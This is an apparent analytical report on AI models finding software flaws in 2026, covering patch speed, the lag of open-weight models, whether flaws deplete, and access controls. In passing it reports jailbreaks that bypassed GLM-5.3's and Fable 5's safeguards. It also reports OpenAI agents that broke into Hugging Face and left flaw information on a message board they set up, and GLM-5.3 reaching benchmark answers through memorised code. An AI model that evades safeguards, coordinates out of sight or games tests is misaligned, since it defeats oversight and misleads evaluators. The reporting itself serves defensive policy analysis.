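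The fastest response of the autumn came in October, after a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues website certificates, had generated several of its signing keys so badly that anyone could work them out. Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three, according to Hackaday. Browser makers can send out such a block remotely, without a conventional software update. Few other programs that rely on certificates have a similar system, so most will take far longer to block the certificates.

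Much of the world's software doesn't update itself. When PHP released its October fixes, 73% of the PHP installations on the internet were running versions that the project no longer supports, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Some Linux suppliers adapted the fix for older versions, but owners had to find out about it and install it. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for the company to install it. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that even confirming that a server had been fixed was difficult, because the version numbers servers reported were unreliable.

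### Protection before the patch arrives

Some defences help even before a flaw is fixed. Memory randomisation, for example, places a program's code and data in different locations each time it runs, so attackers can't easily predict where to find them. It seems to have limited the damage from PHP2Shell. It also helped in May, when attackers exploited a flaw in the web server NGINX, which the AI security firm depthfirst had traced back to 2008, days after its disclosure. With randomisation switched on, as it is by default on most systems, attackers could still crash the server but were unlikely to take it over, according to The Hacker News' *NGINX CVE-2026-42945 Exploited in the Wild, Causing Worker Crashes and Possible RCE* (2026).

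Randomisation mostly delays attackers. GLM 5.3 got past several of Firefox's protections once it had a second flaw. Hacktron tested how long models take to adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to a new target, which is the hard part of that attack. The strongest closed models needed only hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed.

Administrators can also block attacks without a patch. For the Linux flaw that Ge reported, they could switch off the rarely needed network feature that the known exploit uses, and Red Hat and AlmaLinux published firewall rules that discard the unusual traffic the attack depends on. The attacks confirmed on Palo Alto Networks firewalls came through management pages that their owners had left open to the internet. Closing off such a page takes minutes and also protects against later flaws in it. Such measures are the best defence available to owners of old equipment,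 which may never get a patch.

The last option is to choose what to patch first. CISA now recommends fixing a flaw within as little as three days when attackers are already using it, when they could automate the attack, or when the affected system is exposed to the internet. Because so few flaws are known to be exploited, an organisation following this rule can fix the worst of them even if it falls behind on the rest. But organisations get no warning from the rule about first-of-their-kind attacks, which quick exploits make possible.

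### Measurements that are missing

Nobody has published the dates needed to answer this question directly. For each serious flaw, researchers would need to know when the fix became visible, when it shipped, when half and then 90% of users had installed it, and when the first attack came. Mozilla, Google and Microsoft can see how quickly their updates spread and could publish that data without exposing anyone. If Firefox's move to weekly releases helped, fixes should be reaching its users sooner, and attacks on recently fixed flaws should have become rarer.

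Honeypot operators could supply the date of the first attack. Amazon and Forescout both found early attacks by searching old records once they knew what to look for. Several operators could repeat that search for every flaw found through the early-access programmes, six and twelve months after publication, and report all the results, including flaws with no sign of attack.

To separate prevented attacks from attacks that nobody wanted to make, researchers could compare flaws of similar severity in similar products, some found by the programmes and some by other people, and check how many machines were still unpatched when each flaw became public. They could also ask independent testers to build exploits for a random sample of the patched flaws. If most of the sample could be exploited and attackers still had not used those flaws, the patches probably prevented attacks. If most could not be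 exploited, early access would have little to do with the low rate of attacks.

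## How long do defenders stay ahead of openly available models?

Project Glasswing's members could use Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026. By about the end of August, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which built exploits nearly as well in Anthropic's tests. By that measure, the members' lead lasted just under five months. Most published estimates of the usual gap fall between three and seven months. That is long enough for a company that controls both its code and its updates to find and fix flaws, but too short for much open-source software.

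Defenders' lead is the time from when vetted defenders get a capability until attackers have an equal one without controls. It ends when a rival company releases an equally strong model with weak safeguards, someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, or attackers steal or misuse a restricted model.

### Rivals, open weights and misuse

Rival companies caught up with Anthropic fastest. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured, both in April. Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor therefore lasted weeks at most. But defenders stayed ahead of attackers, because OpenAI also screens its customers' security requests.

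A developer that releases a model's weights cannot monitor the copies, add a filter later or withdraw the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

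Benchmarks cannot predict when someone will steal or misuse a restricted model. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and a stolen Daybreak login could give an attacker a model with far fewer safeguards. A restricted model can also do harm without an outside attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up a message board and left information there about flaws that helped them get in.

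### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI's October estimate is specific to cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of security benchmarks. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short security tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also judged GLM-5.2 about equal in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

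*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general ability instead. For each major open-weight release, it counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

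The table adds three estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports one by Lyptus Research, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general estimate.

| Estimate (2026) | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, April | 5.7 months | Hacking tasks, by the time they take human experts |
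| Epoch AI, May | 4 months | General benchmarks |
| AISI, July | 4 to 7 months | Short security tasks and simulated network attacks |
| Mozilla, September | 4.4 months | Length of the general tasks that models can complete |
| Barry, October | 6 to 7 months | Index of security benchmarks |
| Raschka, December | 3 months | Index of general benchmarks |

### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models have caught up faster in some skills than in others. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but far behind at building exploits (54.4% to 78.0%). A general index, such as the one Raschka used, can therefore greatly understate the gap in exploit building, the skill that matters most to attackers.

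Results also depend on whether models have seen the test material before. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. The security firm Irregular found signs of this when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the finding is a reason to doubt the scores but doesn't show whether open or closed models benefit more.

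Researchers also measure the lead using different start and end dates. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so he leaves out Mythos Preview and the two months in which Glasswing's members had a Mythos model and the public had none. His method therefore underestimates the lead of vetted defenders. The gap also grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro can be either 64 or 93 days behind. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months also depends on the end date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, while counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives about when Mythos Preview appeared.

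Some people who download a strong model cannot run it. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. But attackers can rent access, as Ament and colleagues did for their attack on Firefox. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects an underground market in hosted open-weight models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen logins.

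### Anthropic's June forecast

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It described this as the continuation of a long-term trend but gave no calculation.

The first such open-weight model appeared after only about three months. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived". Kumari reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks on a harder internal test, and Mythos in 6%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

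Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. But Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's skill at exploits, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment also supports that view.

It is still unclear whether many companies will have such models by June 2027. OpenAI and Z.ai already have them, but two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on Anthropic's harder test. Ament and colleagues noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM 5.3 at this kind of work, based on early benchmark figures. Still, attackers need only one downloadable model, so Anthropic was too optimistic about the part of its forecast that matters most to defenders.

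It is less clear how much harm follows when the lead ends. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because there was little public evidence of change a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a run of critical flaws later that month, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous. PHP2Shell, the best known of those flaws, is weak evidence against his view, because the open-weight models that Hacktron tried could not adapt the exploit to new targets.

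### Delaying a release to gain time

In early August OpenAI said it would delay its next model, Astra, because the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. Days later OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had reached only the level below, "High" on OpenAI's scale. By mid-November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on general release, so the delay lasted about three months at most.

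Delaying a model's public release lengthens defenders' lead only if they can use the model in the meantime. Glasswing gave them that access in the spring. In August, however, OpenAI offered defenders a weaker model than the one it was holding back. The delay gave the company more time to prepare safeguards, but those defenders could not search their code with Astra's full ability.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A typical Firefox fix in Anthropic's study took 19 days to go from public code to a release, so even a partner that found and fixed a flaw on the first day might not have got the fix to users before Z.ai released the weights.

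Delays also keep good tools from defenders outside the programmes. Saxe complained in June that access to the best models was becoming more restricted just as open-weight models made strong hacking tools available to everyone. A delay by one American company does not slow Chinese developers of open-weight models. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the US government's order had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that the government's unpredictable approach to access was driving customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

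Restricting Mythos probably gave defenders about two more months after June, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made the dispute over the restriction irrelevant. His conclusion was premature, because GLM-5.2 was about as good as a model from February and scored zero on the test where GLM-5.3 later scored 4%.

### The lead and the time repairs take

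The table follows two imaginary flaws that Mythos Preview could have found in April. One is in a company's own product, which updates automatically. The company takes two weeks to confirm the flaw and another two to patch it, Anthropic's average for serious flaws that got a patch. Users get the update 11 days later, when Windows Autopatch would force a restart. The other flaw is in an open-source library. Its maintainers hear about it on 22 May, the date of Anthropic's first public count, and use the full 90 days. The products that contain the library then take 45 days to update, the time Anthropic's rule allowed.

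| Step | Company's own product | Open-source library |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get Mythos Preview | 7 April | 7 April |
| The people who can fix the flaw have a confirmed report | 21 April | 22 May |
| Patch released | 5 May | 20 August |
| Most users have installed it | 16 May | 4 October |
| GLM-5.3 available to download | about 31 August | about 31 August |
| Result | 15 weeks to spare | 5 weeks too late |

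The company needs 39 days, so it would finish in time even if the lead were only the 64 days Raschka measured. The library needs 180 days, which is longer than most estimates of the lead. Even 180 days is optimistic for open-source projects, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May were still unpatched in early September. Flaws still in Anthropic's queue did not benefit from the lead.

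These dates assume that nobody works out the flaw from its patch. If someone does, users could have only days to install the fix, however long the defenders' lead.

The lead is long enough for browsers, Windows and online services, whose makers employ the programmers and control the updates. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues in its own systems on the first day of its emergency sprint. The lead can also be long enough for a well-run library. wolfSSL's corrected version came out on 8 April, nearly five months before GLM-5.3, which was plenty of time for device makers that knew their products contained wolfSSL and could update them.

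Defenders' lead is too short for projects whose volunteers already have a backlog, and for companies that depend on their code. It does almost nothing for unsupported software or for devices whose makers have gone out of business, and an extra month or two would not help them much.

### A direct measurement of the lead

AISI is well placed to measure defenders' lead because it already tests both closed and open-weight models. It could test each new model on a private set of flaws that became known after the model's training ended, and score finding and exploiting separately. For every open-weight release, it could report how many days had passed since vetted defenders first received a model with the same score. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates what open-weight models can do, so it could also repeat the tests with more computing time to see whether patient attackers can catch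 up sooner.

Attackers may take weeks or months to start using a new open-weight model, and that delay would add to the defenders' lead. Investigators who recover attackers' tools, as Google's did in November, could record which models the tools used and when those models came out. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how often they detect misuse of a less restricted model and how long they take to notice it. Researchers could then compare the lead with software makers' records of how long fixes take to reach users.

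## Does the supply of flaws run out?

A project can run low on the flaws that one model can find, but stronger models have so far kept finding more. OpenAI found 166 flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine when it searched the Linux kernel in July, and 948 when it searched in October with a newer model. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if repairs leave attackers with fewer flaws to find, even after attackers get better models too. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2004 about whether repairs do this.

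### Early attempts to measure depletion

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested the common belief that hunting for flaws makes software safer. He reasoned that if hunters were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a given release as it aged. Using a US government database, he looked at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in any. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only one year out of four showed a clear decline.

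Rescorla then pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline because young programs cannot contain old flaws. Even so, the pooled data implied that half of the flaws would remain undiscovered after about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, and severe flaws ran out no faster than minor ones.

He also pointed out that publishing a flaw does harm, because attackers use it against people who have not installed the patch. In his model, publishing reduces the total harm only if

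*p* × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

Here *p* is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, secret harm is the damage they do before anyone notices, and public harm is the damage that follows publication. If the two harms are equal, *p* has to be above one half for publishing to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought *p* was usually tiny, so he suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them. When a critic objected that people tend to find the same flaws, Rescorla accepted that nobody had studied this enough. AI has since raised *p*, which favours publishing, but it has also made exploits quicker to build from patches, which raises public harm.

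Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found better evidence of depletion in a study of seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security. Of the reported flaws, 62% had been in the code from the start, and people reported these old flaws less often over time. The decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had expected a faster decline, and later added a note to say so.

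Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, though today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

A falling count can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 flaw reports from Mozilla and smaller sets from two other projects. They found no general decline in the rate of fixes, and in Mozilla the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them.

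In 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to Anthropic. The flaw was present for nearly all of the period that Shi and colleagues studied. The researchers were probably right that OpenBSD had improved, but they could measure only the depletion of flaws that people could find with the tools of the time.

### How large a stock remains

In a simple model, programmers add *b* new flaws a month to some software, and defenders remove a share *r* of all its flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at *b* divided by *r*, where removals equal additions.

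| New flaws a month (*b*) | Share removed a month (*r*) | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% (Rescorla's fastest estimate) | about 4,300 |
| 100 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20% | 500 |
| 20 | 5% | 400 |

If 5% of the remaining flaws are removed each month, the stock takes about 14 months to get halfway to its final level. At 20%, it takes about three months. The stock never reaches zero unless programmers stop adding flaws. Repairs can be worth making even when the stock does not shrink, because without them it would grow. Whelan (2004) made a similar point in reply to Rescorla on a security mailing list, describing a man who stops bailing out a leaking ship because the water level has not fallen and goes to trim the sails instead.

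But a smaller stock of flaws may not help much against a determined attacker. Rescorla cites an argument by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, because they need to find only one while defenders need to find them all. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one among 500 is over 99%. It falls to half when about 70 are left. If defenders remove 20% of flaws a month, keeping the stock at 70 would require programmers to add no more than 14 a month.

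The model's weakest point is its assumption that defenders can always remove the same share of the stock. Maintainers can fix only so many flaws a month, however many there are. If they can fix 80 and programmers add 100, the stock grows by 20 every month and never levels off. The share they can remove also falls as the easy flaws disappear and the hard ones remain. A patch removes a flaw from the attackers' supply only when users install it, so software that nobody updates keeps all its flaws.

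A new AI model also adds to the stock of flaws. Flaws that no tool could find did no harm in practice, but they become available to attackers as soon as a model can find them. In the stock model, this is equivalent to adding thousands of flaws at once, even though nobody has written new code.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Defenders only need to find the flaws that attackers would have found. If they find a share *d* of these and fix a share *q* of what they find, attackers lose *d* × *q* of their supply. Anthropic counted about 12% of its open-source reports as patched in November. If defenders fix that share and *d* is 80%, attackers lose about 10% of their supply. If defenders fix 90% instead, attackers lose 72%. These figures are also illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* for the new models.

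Two 2017 studies addressed a related question, how often different people find the same flaw, and reached different results. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. The flaws in that collection lasted 6.9 years on average.

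Many people search browsers and Android for flaws, whereas the owners of a private collection have good reason to choose flaws that others will miss. RAND's figure of 5.7% a year is probably closer to the rate at which others find the flaws that a skilled espionage group keeps in reserve. If defenders found and fixed that share of the reserve in a year, about 94% of it would remain.

AI has made rediscovery more common, at least for some flaws. Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw to an online shop. A staff member who triaged reports for the shop told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days, according to The Decoder. But Anand picked this case because it was striking, and flaws that only one person finds don't produce such stories.

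The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are a less selective sample. Garrity found them in a ledger with 202 fixed findings, so they make up about 9% of that group if all 18 are in it. This probably underestimates the overlap, because the findings had waited at most about five months and the count leaves out flaws that other people found and kept quiet about. Garrity expects the number to grow as the unreported findings age.

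The Linux run suggests a higher figure. Help Net Security reported that by the end of the run, developers had fixes or public discussions under way for 403 of the 948 flaws. If other people had found all 403, the overlap would be 43%. Some of the reports probably came from OpenAI itself, which would make the overlap smaller, but counting flaws that others found privately would increase it.

These figures are consistent with Rescorla's 2004 suggestion that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while the supply of other flaws is large and hardly shrinks as people find them. Defenders with good tools can remove the obvious flaws, which protects users against attackers with ordinary skills. The harder ones matter mostly to espionage groups and to anyone who gets a stronger model first.

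### When both sides get better tools

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Once both search thoroughly, defenders find nearly all the flaws that attackers find and can fix them first.

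The argument works only if defenders fix the flaws they find. The table shows how many flaws attackers have found and defenders have not fixed, in hypothetical software with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other.

| Each side finds | Defenders fix 12% of what they find | Defenders fix 90% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
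| 20% | 20 | 16 |
| 50% | 47 | 28 |
| 80% | 72 | 22 |
| 100% | 88 | 10 |

With a 90% repair rate, attackers do best when each side finds a little over half of the flaws. Beyond that point, better tools help defenders. With a 12% repair rate, better tools help attackers however many flaws each side finds. The turning point appears only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. In reality, the two sides' searches are not independent, because they may use the same models. This makes the defenders' list of flaws more like the attackers' list, which helps defenders only if they fix the flaws on it.

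Firefox's defenders may gain a lasting advantage because its owner repairs most of the flaws it finds, while the same AI models make small volunteer projects less safe.

### Searching the same software again

Searching the same program repeatedly is the most direct way to test whether its flaws run out. OpenAI has published three results for Linux. GPT-5.5-Cyber developed 24 exploits that gave full control, TechRadar reported. In July GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO, and the October run produced 948 for $1,213,430.

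OpenAI concluded that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. This is probably true, but the runs do not isolate the effect of the model, because OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much in October as in July, and the pipeline may have improved. Per dollar, the newer model found about 2.4 times as many flaws, a smaller improvement than the increase in the raw counts.

The code also differed, because the October run used the latest kernel. Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* noted that the count rose fivefold even though developers had kept patching between the runs. Those patches should have made flaws harder to find. New code since July may have added some, though hardly hundreds of serious ones in three months, and unfixed flaws from July could appear in both counts. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the stronger model and the extra spending.

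If defenders had July's model and attackers had October's, the defenders' 166 flaws could cover at most 18% of the attackers' 948, so fixing them all would leave at least 782. If the defenders had the newer model instead, they might find nearly everything the attackers could. Much of the defenders' advantage therefore depends on continuing to have newer models than attackers, whatever happens to the total supply of flaws.

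The hardened kernel in Google's kernelCTF reward programme is a smaller target, but it also still had exploitable flaws after years of rewards. Google had accepted 26 new root exploits for it in 2026. OpenAI estimated that the 21 exploits its own pipeline built would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them all.

Mozilla's Firefox has the longest public record of searches by successive models. ITPro reported that after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws that had either remained or been introduced since. Firefox therefore still had serious flaws in the autumn, despite a thorough clean-up in the spring. Because the 271 included flaws of every severity and the 81 only high-severity ones, comparing them does not show whether the total is falling.

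In one comparison that did use identical code, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The number of flaws stayed the same, but many more became usable in an attack. A maintainer who leaves a flaw unfixed because nobody can exploit it may have to reconsider after the next model release.

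The results for cURL are more encouraging. Most of the flaws found there since the Mythos Preview scan have been low severity, though the October release fixed a serious one. The supply of serious flaws in cURL may be shrinking even though reports keep coming, but few projects have had as much attention.

Across Linux as a whole, developers now fix far more flaws per release. TechSpot (2026) described a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which the average stayed at about 500 CVE records per release for several years, then rose to nearly 2,000. ENTER.CO reported that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws across all software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Counts would rise like this at the start of a successful clean-up, while defenders worked through a large stock of old flaws, but they would also rise if better models kept enlarging the stock.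 Only a later fall in the counts, with as much searching as before, would suggest that the clean-up was succeeding.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Finding flaws one at a time raises *r* in the stock model. Other methods stop programmers from adding certain flaws, which lowers *b*.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most memory errors, including the kind Stenberg made in cURL in 2020. Microsoft has attributed about 70% of its security flaws to memory errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its developers began writing much of the new code in memory-safe languages. The developers did not have to rewrite the old code to get this result, because most of Android's memory errors were in recent code.

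The benefit of memory-safe languages varies from project to project. An informal analysis, *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, found that the share of flaws caused by memory errors was less than half as large in OpenBSD as in Microsoft's and Mozilla's software. A memory-safe language would not have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, in which the code lacked a check on the length of a fingerprint.

Formal proofs can rule out more flaws than searches can, because a proof establishes that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, while a search only reports the failures it finds. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to fix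 bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete the proofs.

The guarantees are narrow. The proof for one library, written for RISC-V processors, shows only that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. It does not rule out other kinds of mistake. Someone also has to choose which property to prove, and a proof that wolfSSL never crashes would have been true even though attackers could forge certificates. The 123 libraries are a small part of open source, since Anthropic has sent flaw reports to 680 projects. But a proof that developers recheck after every change holds no matter which model attackers have, and no search for flaws can guarantee that.

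Developers can also run models on new code before they release it, which Anthropic expects to eventually make software far more secure. Fixing a flaw at this stage is easier than fixing an old one, because the programmer still remembers the code and no user has to install a patch. In the stock model, catching 80% of new flaws before release cuts *b* from 100 to 20. At a removal rate of 5%, the stock then settles at 400, which is lower than if defenders removed flaws four times as fast but did not check new code before release. As with older code, though, an attacker can search the released code a year later with a model that the developers did not have.

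### More code, and code written by AI

AI also increases the amount of new code. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted up to 33 reported flaws per million lines of new or altered code, and expected the figure to rise as people found more flaws. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, so most software probably has more flaws per line. If programmers with AI write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, *b* doubles. Checks before release then have to catch half of the new flaws to keep the stock where it was.

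AI-written code could have fewer flaws per line, particularly if the model writes in a memory-safe language and tests its own work. But a model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands something may miss the mistake for the same reason when it checks the code. Cloudflare's advice to search for flaws with one model and validate with another applies here too.

The overall effect will probably differ between large software makers and everyone else. A browser maker can pay to have every change checked, but a small business that asks a model to build its booking system may never check the code, and attackers can search many such systems cheaply.

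### Testing on frozen code

The cleanest test would be to repeatedly search an unchanged copy of one program. If the same model, with the same budget, finds fewer and fewer new flaws and eventually none, it has found all it can. Researchers could then give the copy to the next model. If that model finds only a few minor flaws, the supply is running out, but if it finds hundreds of serious ones, the first model had reached its own limit. Irregular's experience with GLM-5.3, which remembered code from its training, is a reason to use code written after both models' training ended.

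Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, using a method biologists use to count fish. If one search finds 200 flaws, another finds 150, and 50 are in both sets, the second search found a quarter of the first one's flaws. This suggests that its 150 flaws are about a quarter of the total, which would be about 600. The estimate is too low if both searches favour the same easy flaws, as similar models probably do.

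OpenAI could answer part of the question from its existing records by publishing how many of July's 166 Linux flaws reappeared in October, and how many of the 948 were in code that had not changed since July. Mozilla could publish the age of every serious flaw it fixes. If old flaws became rare while searching continued at the same rate, repairs would be reducing the supply of flaws in Firefox, and most of the remaining ones would come from new code.

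## Who gets access, and what do the controls cost?

By late 2026, most defenders who could prove their identity and pay for a subscription could apply for a less restricted model. The controls still keep out some people with good reasons to use one, such as independent researchers who need Anthropic's models to write exploits. In June they shut out almost everyone outside the United States for more than two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested whether their tiers block attack work, with roughly the results they intended. Their tests didn't measure how much ordinary defensive work the controls block.

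### Countries and sectors

The roughly 50 organisations that first joined Glasswing were all based or headquartered in the United States, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. The eleven launch partners that Anthropic named were nine technology or security companies, a bank and a nonprofit foundation, with no hospitals, utilities or public bodies among them.

European regulators objected quickly. In Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), Michael Theurer, the German central bank's chief supervisor, argued that European banks needed the model, which only some American banks had, to protect themselves. The White House also contributed to the gap. The Next Web reported that it had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access, when no European government had it.

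In May, after Anthropic denied the European Union access to Mythos, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* listed Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA among the companies already using it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. European companies that accepted the offer were therefore delayed by about a month, but probably gave up little capability.

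Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI model and why India's inclusion matters?* noted that India was among them, although it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Anthropic also offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access days later because of the US export order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

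| Date (2026) | Who could get a Mythos model | Countries | Sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 invited organisations | United States | Mostly technology and security |
| 2 June | About 150 more | More than 15 | Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware added |
| 12 June | Nobody (Mythos 5) | None | None |
| 26 June | Selected organisations (Mythos 5) | United States | Critical infrastructure |
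| 6 October | Approved applicants | No published breakdown | No published breakdown |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's rules now admit many more kinds of organisation, but outsiders cannot tell how many hospitals or water utilities have joined, or where they are.

### Small organisations and lone researchers

Regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms can qualify for Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to the Spanish text of its announcement in NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*. The conditions may still put them off. Anthropic does not offer the programme on its free plan, and people on the cheapest paid plan must buy extra credits to use a Mythos model. Organisations must also confirm that they replace their access keys at least every seven days, which a water company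 with one computer technician may never have done.

Small operators also depend more on special access than software makers do. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the public version could search source code for flaws but blocked searches of finished programs, SecurityWeek reported. A software maker has the source code, but a hospital that bought the software usually doesn't. The hospital would therefore have needed verified access to search the software for flaws with Opus 5, while the maker would not.

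Researchers working alone need a record of reporting flaws to qualify for Defense Access, so newcomers can't use it to build that record. Some open-source maintainers work under pseudonyms and may forgo access rather than show the required photo ID.

Looser checks let in people such as Max Justicz, the chief technology officer of a robotics start-up, who looks for software flaws as a hobby. He told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz recounted in November, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that Justicz pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked for others at least as bad. Two hours later the model returned a severe one that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian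 Project, which maintains the code and has patched it. There is no known sign that anyone exploited the flaw.

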